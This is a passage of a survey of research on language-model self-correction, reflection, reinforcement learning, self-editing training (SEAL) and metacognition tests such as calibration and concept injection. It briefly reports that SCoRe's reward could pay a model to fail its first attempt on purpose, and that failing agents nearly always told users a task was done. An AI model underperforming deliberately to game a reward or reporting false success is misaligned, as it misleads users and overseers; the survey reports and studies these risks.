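The STaR examples always began with a wrong answer, so the model was never trained to keep a right one. Adding examples that began and ended with a right answer fixed this but made the model unlikely to change any answer. The mistakes in the training examples also differed from the mistakes the model made later. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the new ones it was producing.

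Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the model trains on its current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, both attempts improved and the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn the full reward by solving the problem the first time and repeating its answer, so this reward does not specifically encourage it to learn correction.

Their method, SCoRe, makes correction pay in two stages:

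1. The first stage rewards right second answers and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The first answers therefore keep their mistakes, and the model can earn more only by revising them.
2. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress between them.

The bonus is α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a multiplier, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the total reward for the second attempt is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

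Under this reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, while two right answers earn 2, so a model could gain by deliberately failing the first attempt. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy rose by more than seven percentage points. A penalty for drifting too far from a reference model probably helped.

The main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction in mathematics. Before training, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts, and after training it rose by 4.4. The model mostly learned when to leave its answer alone, since 14.4 points of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The break rate fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the fix rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5%.

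For programming, however, Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on MBPP problems and tested on HumanEval. Training raised the share of problems it corrected from 7.9% to 15.2%, and its second-attempt score from 56.7% to 64.6%.

SCoRe also did well against voting when both used 32 solutions per mathematics problem. A vote among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5. SCoRe trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may be less effective.

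### Reflect, Retry, Reward: training the critique

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, trained models to write better critiques. When a model failed a task, it wrote a short critique explaining what had gone wrong and tried again with the critique in its prompt. If the retry succeeded, the training rewarded only the words of the critique. They aimed to teach reflection in general rather than answers to particular problems.

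The experiments used two tasks whose answers a program can check. In function calling, the model has to choose the right software tool and fill in its settings. In Countdown, it has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23 with (4 × 23 − 73) × 4.

| Model and task | First try, before → after training | Within two tries, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
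| Qwen2 1.5B, function calling | 32.6% → 48.6% | 34.8% → 52.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, function calling | 66.4% → 72.2% | 69.4% → 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calling | 64.9% → 68.7% | 70.9% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% → 34.9% | 10.2% → 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7% → 41.6% | 38.0% → 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 2.2% → 8.8% | 4.6% → 17.8% |

Averaged across all the models, scores within two tries rose by 9.0 points on function calling and 16.0 points on Countdown. Only failed answers got a second try, so the break rate was zero. After training, Qwen2 7B narrowly beat an untrained Qwen2 model ten times its size on function calling.

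Much of the improvement appeared on the first try, before the model had written any critique. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practicing reflection improved reasoning in general. Alternatively, the critiques may have contained useful information about the task, so rewarding them taught the task indirectly. The errors of the smallest function-calling model fit this second explanation. Training cut the share of calls with the wrong tool from 33.9% to 21.3% and the share with a faulty format from 8.2% to 4.8%, but the share with wrong settings stayed at 25.3%.

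Scores on four general benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics barely changed. Most moved by less than one point, and the largest changes were drops of 2.1 and 2.0 points for Qwen2.5 7B on school and competition mathematics. This is good evidence against serious forgetting, but also evidence against a broad improvement in reasoning, since learning to reflect on Countdown didn't noticeably help with other mathematics. The benchmarks didn't measure whether the models' critiques had become more useful on new tasks, which the researchers leave to future work.

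Each training run used four to eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Some runs needed little data, such as the one that trained Llama 3.1 8B on fewer than 2,000 distinct function-calling queries. Llama 3.2 3B couldn't learn to correct its function calls, and training failed on the smallest models because they were too weak at both the tasks and the reflection.

### Reflection that was there before the training

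Reasoning models often generate phrases such as "Wait, let me check" while working through a problem. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer, or by fine-tuning on the written reasoning of a model trained that way. Neither method needs a prompt that asks for reflection.

Models occasionally reflect even before this training. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found reflection in 0.6% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with nearly all the answers of a reasoning model built from it. When they gave the original model the reasoning model's working up to the point where "wait" appeared, it continued with a reflection in 18.6% of cases. Language models tend to continue text in the style they are given, so this shows that the model could recognise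 where a reflection belonged, but not that its reflections were useful.

The researchers also used a method similar to Tsui's to measure the average difference in internal activity between places just before the word "wait" and matching places where no reflection followed. Strengthening activity along the resulting direction made models reflect more, and weakening it made them reflect less.

| Model, competition mathematics | Unchanged | Reflection turned up | Reflection turned down |
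|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8%, 1,294 tokens | 56.8%, 2,671 tokens | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0%, 1,613 tokens | 57.7%, 2,887 tokens | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 92.7%, 3,585 tokens | 93.5%, 8,959 tokens | 91.2%, 2,439 tokens |

The ordinary models gained 12 to 14 points with no change to their weights. The reasoning model gained less than one point while writing two and a half times as much, perhaps because it was already reflecting about as much as was useful. The effect was sometimes negative, as when Qwen2.5 7B fell from 16.2% to 14.8% on graduate-level science questions.

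### Whether later reflection changes the answer

Long chains of reasoning often contain several candidate answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the first candidate with the final answer for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reflections after a candidate answer left it unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

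Training on reflective text helped mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on sets of solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, with the same total number of tokens in each set. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Training on more examples of successful corrections didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It improved one model's first answers by 7.7 points and increased the contribution of later reflection by 0.1.

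These figures exclude corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model fixes a slip halfway through a calculation, the benefit counts towards that first answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) supports this distinction by separating uses of "wait" that reconsider the working before an answer becomes likely from those that double-check afterwards.

Even the later checking has some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3 8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means that continuing removed about a fifth of the errors.

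*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more negative conclusion. It compares the first solution in a model's working with later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. For Qwen3 8B on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition, the first solution was right and the later one wrong in 15.5% of the remaining cases, while the reverse was true in 5.4%. Yet Kang and colleagues found that stopping the same model early on the same competition cut its accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. This may be because a model can write a bad later solution and still reject it before giving its final answer. The program that stopped the model may also have mistaken some intermediate results for answers, which would exaggerate the loss.

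Small models are less accurate when they abruptly change strategy during a solution. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found such changes in 6.3% of more than a million solutions, mostly from Qwen2.5 1.5B. In mathematics, that model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed strategy and 32.7% when it didn't. Hard problems probably cause both strategy changes and wrong answers, and adjusting for the problem cut the gap to about 8 percentage points.

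Prompting the same model to reconsider every mathematics answer raised accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. Answering again without seeing the first attempt would have left the average unchanged, so reconsidering did help. But the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the score rose only because it began with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that started above about 50% would get worse.

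Models that reason through internal activity instead of written text show evidence of more useful revision. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), one such model settled on an answer and later switched on 32% of multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest, and 52% of the switches ended at the right answer. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, which suggests it was rejecting superficial matches.

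### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, repeating it will eventually stop producing gains. The usual test of this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

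In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the originals with few attempts at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, but the originals overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, since 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that one original model solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, did extend what a model could solve, but the new ability came from the stronger model.

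The opposing argument is that new abilities can come from combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps a model can already perform, which makes long chains of steps possible. For instance, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising each step to 90% lifts the success rate to about 35%. Users would notice that improvement, though whether it counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

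Training has trouble getting started on problems a model never solves, because every attempt earns the same zero reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard training doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve. It proposes using a curriculum, which generally means ordering problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones.

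A more recent experiment suggests that a trained model can differ from the original in only a few token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 4B and a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. The original solved 10.0% on a single attempt and the trained version 19.3%. They then had the original write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain from training.

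Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

These results favour the view that the original model already has most of the necessary abilities. But each substituted token influences everything after it, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the original model's. The original model also couldn't select the substitutions alone, since the method uses the trained model at every step. The ability that training adds may be choosing the right token at a few critical points.

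### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In the experiments described so far, people designed the training and the model only attempted the tasks. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gave the model part of the design work. In its system, SEAL, a model writes a "self-edit", which can contain training examples and settings such as how strongly to adjust the weights.

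SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads new material, writes a self-edit and is then fine-tuned on it. The outer loop tests the updated model and rewards self-edits that improved its score, so the model gradually learns to write better ones.

The researchers tested this on encyclopedia passages with Qwen2.5 7B. The model wrote implications of each passage, trained on them, and then answered questions without access to the passage.

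| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of practice, the model wrote slightly better training material for itself than GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, did. The skill also carried over from studying passages one at a time to studying 200 together. For a single short passage, leaving the text in the prompt would be simpler and more accurate. Storing text in the weights makes more sense when it is too long for the context window.

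In a second test, Llama 3.2 1B chose how to train itself on small visual puzzles, for example by adding rotated copies of the examples. SEAL's self-edits led to a right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the model had practised writing them and 100% with the best settings designed by people. The test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because a model of this kind could solve them with suitable training.

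The outer loop is slow because it trains and tests a separate copy of the model for every self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds each time. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits each would take four to six hours if run one after another. Each passage also needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage, though its mistakes about the passage could then end up in the test as well.

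SEAL also forgets. When the researchers updated one model on a series of passages and retested it on all the earlier ones, its scores on the earlier material gradually declined, though they didn't collapse. The researchers had included nothing to protect old knowledge. They propose penalising updates that lower earlier scores, or restricting changes to directions that interfere less with what the model has already learned. A model that learns continually after deployment would need something like this, because it could otherwise lose what it learned earlier.

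People also still decide most of how SEAL learns. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers new data or rewrites the software around the model. SEAL's model can only fill in a fixed template with data and settings, and a fixed procedure then uses them to train the model.

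## Tests of what models know about themselves

To take over the decisions that people still made for SEAL, a model would have to know what it can and can't do, choose what to study and how, and notice when a way of learning has stopped working. Researchers have tested the first ability in several ways, but have tested the other two much less.

### Three components of metacognition

Liu and van der Schaar divide metacognitive learning into three components, which they illustrate with an athlete taking up a new sport:

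- Metacognitive knowledge covers the learner's abilities, the demands of the task and the merits of different ways to learn. The athlete has good endurance but poor agility, and knows from an earlier sport that it helps to master the basics first.
- Metacognitive planning means deciding what to learn and how. The athlete draws up a training plan that moves from simple drills to complex ones.
- Metacognitive evaluation means tracking progress and judging the plan itself. The athlete records the share of successful passes and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

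A component is intrinsic if the agent makes these decisions while it learns, and extrinsic if people fix them in advance. People build every agent, so the definition doesn't depend on where the ability came from. For example, an agent's decision to review its notes is extrinsic if a program triggers the review after every tenth task, but intrinsic if the agent starts it after noticing that its success rate has stopped rising. By this standard, STaR is almost entirely extrinsic, while Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, picks its own tasks but can't change how it learns them.

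Reflexion's critiques are not metacognitive because they concern a task rather than the agent's learning. After noting that the lamp is on desk 1, a metacognitive agent might observe that notes about object locations have never helped it in a new room, so it should record search strategies instead. Liu and van der Schaar contrast Reflexion with Generative Agents, simulated characters that draw general conclusions from their experiences and use them to plan their days. One character might conclude that it has become interested in academic research. This example is less convincing than the definition, because a new interest is not a judgement about how well a way of learning works.

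They give two reasons why fixed procedures stop working. The first is that tasks change. A procedure that trains a model on its own successful reasoning may work for mathematics but fail for fine motor skills, so people have to design another. The second is that the agent outgrows the procedure, as when the generation–verification gap shrinks.

The second reason also counts against intrinsic metacognition. If a model's ability to judge its answers falls behind its ability to produce them, its ability to judge its own learning may fall behind too. Liu and van der Schaar accept that this could happen and that an agent left alone might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. They therefore favour sharing the work between people and the agent. For example, people could set goals and limits within which the agent manages its learning, or hand over responsibility gradually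 as the agent proves trustworthy.

They also argue that many of the ingredients already exist. They cite models that sort mathematics problems by the skills needed, pick out useful training tasks, and write new tasks for themselves as computer programs. Letting a model choose its own tasks often worked better than using human-designed selection formulas. But they found few systems, if any, that revise how they learn, and they say the advantage of intrinsic metacognition still needs systematic testing.

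The alternative views that Liu and van der Schaar discuss are mostly related lines of research. Researchers in metareasoning, a field that began decades before language models, study how much computation to spend on a problem. A route planner, for example, might stop searching because a slightly shorter route isn't worth the wait. Other researchers have proposed metacognition as a way for agents to handle ambiguous or unfamiliar problems, or have studied how much metacognition people need when they use a language model. Liu and van der Schaar reply that this work concerns performing tasks, while theirs concerns learning to perform them. None of the work they discuss addresses whether an agent could improve just as well without metacognition.

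### Calibration and discrimination

The most basic metacognitive knowledge is whether an answer is likely to be right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

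Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right:

| Model | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all | 60% for all | 60% | 0.5 |
| B | 90% for all | 80% for all | 86% | 1.0 |
| C | 90% for five, 50% for one | 90% for one, 50% for three | 74% | 0.79 |

For self-correction, discrimination matters more than calibration. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Model B is overconfident, yet a user who distrusted every answer below 85% confidence would catch all its mistakes. If Model C revised only the four answers it gave with 50% confidence, it would retry three of its four mistakes and risk only one of its six right answers.

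Lee's experiment with three handwritten exam answers shows how much recent models' confidence can differ from their accuracy. The models rated their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. In the table, accuracy and average confidence come from the version of the task without context, while the correlation combines four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
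|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol resembles Model A. Its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, and it was the only model with a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, though the correlation was weak. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, so a person who checked only their least confident answers would have checked the ones more likely to be right. These correlations may not hold more widely, because the test used only three texts. A model that repeated one mistake with high confidence would get a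 negative correlation here even if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on other questions.

### Guessing and declining to answer

A much broader test is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models. The model may decline to answer, and the company defines the "hallucination rate" as

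incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Right answers don't appear in this formula, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on the version of the test introduced in October 2026, meaning it gave a wrong answer to about 4 of every 100 questions it failed to answer correctly. In November, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

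A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably can't answer many of the questions and declines most of them. A test of self-knowledge would also have to count how often a model declines questions it could have answered.

A model can also know a lot and still have a high rate of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and had the highest net score, 67. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it gave one point for a right answer, deducted one for a wrong answer and gave none for declining. If that rule still applies, Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

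Under this rule, a guess with probability p of being right changes the score by p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above 50%. An ideal model would still make some mistakes, because four in ten of its 60% guesses would be wrong. On an ordinary test with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Training a model to do well on such tests can therefore teach it to guess even when its internal confidence is low.

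The tendency to guess can change quickly from one model to the next. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on the October version, which removed questions that had become too easy, so its rate of 59% doesn't show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra. Whether a model declines to answer also depends on the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol usually guessed at facts, but it refused to match Lee's texts to ages in 15 sessions. In 12 of these, the prompt said that the texts came from a community-college exam.

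Agents that work through many steps are also overconfident. Lee cites *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2026) as evidence. In the experiments by Xu, Yin and colleagues on tools that had changed, agents that failed nearly always told the user that the task was done. An agent that misjudges whether it succeeded can also write the wrong lesson in its playbook.

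Longer reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which stronger reasoning came with poorer discrimination, and an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 couldn't tell how long its own reasoning had been. Weatherhead and colleagues found that models marketed for reasoning were no better than other models at revising their own trick questions.

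### Behavioural tests that don't rely on self-report

A model can also discriminate well without knowing anything about itself. A question about a minor nineteenth-century chemist looks hard to almost anyone, so a model can lower its confidence without using any information about its own memory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns against treating such results as evidence of metacognition. Developers can also improve calibration by rescaling a model's confidence afterwards, without changing the model itself.

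In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tried to separate self-knowledge from these outside clues. The method comes from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can avoid a test when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results are in the prompt. The goal is to maximise the team's score, so the model should pass the questions it is likely to get wrong to the teammate.

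Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, and then measured how well a model's earlier success predicted its decision to answer, adjusting for clues such as topic, question length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. Many of the 17 models, released from early 2024 to August 2025, showed a significant effect, and newer models generally did better. But the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which means that earlier success accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in decisions that the other clues left unexplained.

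The weak result has more than one cause. For models whose answer probabilities are available, those probabilities predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.5 to 0.75, so any internal signal of confidence may be a poor guide to correctness. Uncertainty across the options predicted the decision to delegate better than correctness did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models also used misleading clues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. Some rarely deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record.

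Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, with gains of 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. The other models had some self-knowledge in this test but didn't use it well enough to benefit the team.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The prompt tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then avoid it. A control prompt says only that the earlier answer was lost in transmission, which shows how often the model changes its answer without being told it was wrong.

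Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best the increase was about half of what perfect self-prediction would produce. Ackerman tested alternative strategies, such as choosing at random, and none could explain the results on both question sets for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Models were more likely to change answers they were unsure of. But a model that can predict its own answers should be better at changing confident ones, because those are easier to predict and avoid.

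### Detecting an injected concept

Ackerman's games infer self-knowledge from a model's choices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal state directly and asked the model about it. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested Claude models up to Opus 4.1, from August 2025. The method, called concept injection, has three steps:

1. Record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text, as it prepares to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread."
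2. Subtract the average activations for similar requests about other words. This leaves a pattern associated with bread.
3. Explain to the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, then add the pattern while it answers whether it detects one.

Lindsey requires a model's description of an internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state. The model also must not have inferred the state by reading its own output, so a detection counted only if it came before the model wrote the injected word. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. If an injection makes "love" the most likely next word, a model could write "I am thinking about love" without recognising anything about itself.

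Asking the model whether it detects an unusual thought makes this explanation less likely, because the word "love" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes". But the injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The experiments still support the final requirement only indirectly.

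At the best injection strength and layer, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then wrote that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt didn't explain injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. The successful reports contained details that the model may have invented, such as descriptions of how the thought felt.

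In an experiment closer to self-correction, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 answered that it had not. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model answered that the word was intentional. This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not only on how well the word fitted the conversation.

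*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extended this work to open-weight models and examined how they detect injected patterns. In Gemma 3 27B, some internal features respond to the injected pattern and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3% of trials) as when there was one, so its answers did not indicate whether a pattern had been injected.

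The same paper traced the ability to one stage of training by testing successive versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses did not produce reliable detection, which appeared after direct preference optimisation, where a model learns from pairs of responses to favour one over the other. Shuffling which response in each pair was preferred removed nearly all of the effect.

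Some assistant training also seems to hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its rate of false claims from 0% to 7.3%, but Gemma both detected and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. In another experiment, training one small addition to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false claims. Low scores on these tests may partly reflect how developers train models to talk about themselves.

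Detecting an injected concept is still much easier to define than detecting a mistake. The injection is an artificial disturbance that doesn't fit the conversation, whereas a model can misread a question and answer it wrongly through normal processing. Neither set of experiments tested whether models that detect more injections also catch more of their own errors.

### Monitoring and controlling internal activity

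Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, studied the activations that ordinary sentences produce in a model. They adapted neurofeedback, in which a person sees a measure of their own brain activity and learns to change it. They chose one direction in the activations of a Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 model and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along that direction. After reading many labelled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence.

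Accuracy improved with more examples. It was highest when the direction matched a meaningful distinction, in this case between moral and immoral behaviour, and lower for directions that accounted for little of the variation in the model's activity. The models did significantly worse than an ideal observer with access to the activations. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

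The models could also shift their activity towards a requested label. The effect was much larger when a model wrote its own sentence than when the researchers supplied one. A model writing its own sentence can change its activity indirectly by choosing suitable words, which it then reads back, so only the test with supplied sentences shows control without that help.

A model could predict the label without monitoring itself, by judging from the sentence whether the behaviour was moral. The researchers say their test doesn't reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a stronger test, in which models report which of their internal beliefs is dominant. Injecting a state that represented a competing belief shifted the models' reports even though the text was unchanged, so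 reading the text alone can't explain the shift.

### Whether explanations match the process

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work that compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations with its internal computations. For a calculation involving a square root, the model correctly reported its intermediate steps. When it added 36 and 59, one of its mechanisms produced an approximate sum near 92, but its explanation omitted this and described steps the model had not used. Both answers were correct, so checking them would not have shown which explanation was faithful.

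Explanations of mistakes have the same problem. After 603 sessions of the age-matching task, Lee revealed the writers' ages and asked the model to explain its choices. Only four explanations blamed the texts or the set-up. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in most of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. GPT-4o mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114, although the two models were about equally inaccurate. The difference probably reflects how each model writes about mistakes more than how well it understands them.

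The models could not use these accounts to correct their later judgements, because each session started afresh. Lee suggests showing the texts again in a different order within the same session, but a model could pass that test by remembering the ages it had just seen. Testing it on texts by new writers would show whether it had learned anything general from its diagnosis.

Adding a reminder to the prompt that people may adapt their writing to their audience did help GPT-5.6 Sol, raising its accuracy from 63% to 84%. The model could evidently use this idea but often didn't without the reminder. The reminder had no detectable effect on the three weakest models, so a good prompt may bring out an existing ability but not create one. In both cases, a person rather than the model recognised what was missing.

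### What self-improvement would still require

| Component | Shown | Partial | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Some models can use their own confidence in decisions and detect some injected concepts | Confidence often separates right from wrong answers poorly, and the result depends on the task and the model's training | Whether better self-knowledge makes an agent learn faster |
| Planning | Models can propose tasks and write training data that raises their scores | People still set the goals and the available ways to learn | Whether an agent can choose well between notes, practice and training as its needs change |
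| Evaluation | Models can judge some kinds of answer, and outside tests can identify useful lessons | Agents judge the value of their own lessons poorly | Whether an agent can recognise over months of work that its way of learning has failed, and replace it |

The evidence on evaluation is the most discouraging. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues found that agents couldn't identify which of their own lessons were useful, though a randomised experiment could. Hu tried to make lesson writing improve with experience but found no reliable gain.

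Liu and van der Schaar propose measuring how quickly an agent gains new abilities, measuring how well it learns an unfamiliar task, or testing each of its components separately. Testing the components separately would be the most informative but would require the most resources. For example, to find out whether an agent chose the right task to study, researchers would have to train copies of it on the tasks it rejected. The tests would also have to change as the agent improved, because tasks that were once usefully challenging would become too easy.

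One reasonable objection is that useful self-improvement may not need human-like metacognition. Natural selection produced complex organisms without any of them understanding the process. The randomised playbook experiment improved agents through a fixed program that measured which lessons worked, and the agents didn't need to understand why. Weatherhead and colleagues don't require human-like processes either. They test only whether a model's second attempt avoids the fault found in its first, and the models usually failed.

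The objection is convincing about introspection. Liu and van der Schaar's definition does not require an agent to inspect its activations. An agent could learn from a log that it fails 70% of tasks involving refunds, then practise those tasks or pass them to a person. For the purposes of learning, such a log would be metacognitive knowledge, and it might be more reliable than the model's own confidence.

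It is less convincing as an argument against evaluation. If the test of the refund tasks is faulty, the log will be wrong too. Something has to detect that the test no longer distinguishes better work from worse. An agent wouldn't need human-like thought to do this, but it would need evidence from outside the test.

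## Systems built to improve themselves, and what people still supplied

An improvement loop needs more than a supply of new ideas. To run one without people, a system would have to do seven jobs:

1. Choose the goal.
2. Make the tasks or experiments it will learn from.
3. Propose a change.
4. Test the change by a measure that the change can't corrupt.
5. Work out why the change succeeded or failed.
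6. Store what is worth keeping.
7. Revise this procedure when it stops working, and decide where to spend computing power.

For the agent that reports monthly sales, someone has to decide that accuracy matters more than speed, collect data from past months for the agent to practise on, suggest a rule about refunds, and check the agent's totals against the correct ones. They also have to find out whether the rule or luck raised the score, and save the rule if it helped. Finally, they have to notice when new rules have stopped helping and spend the budget on something else, such as retraining the model.

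### Two early loops

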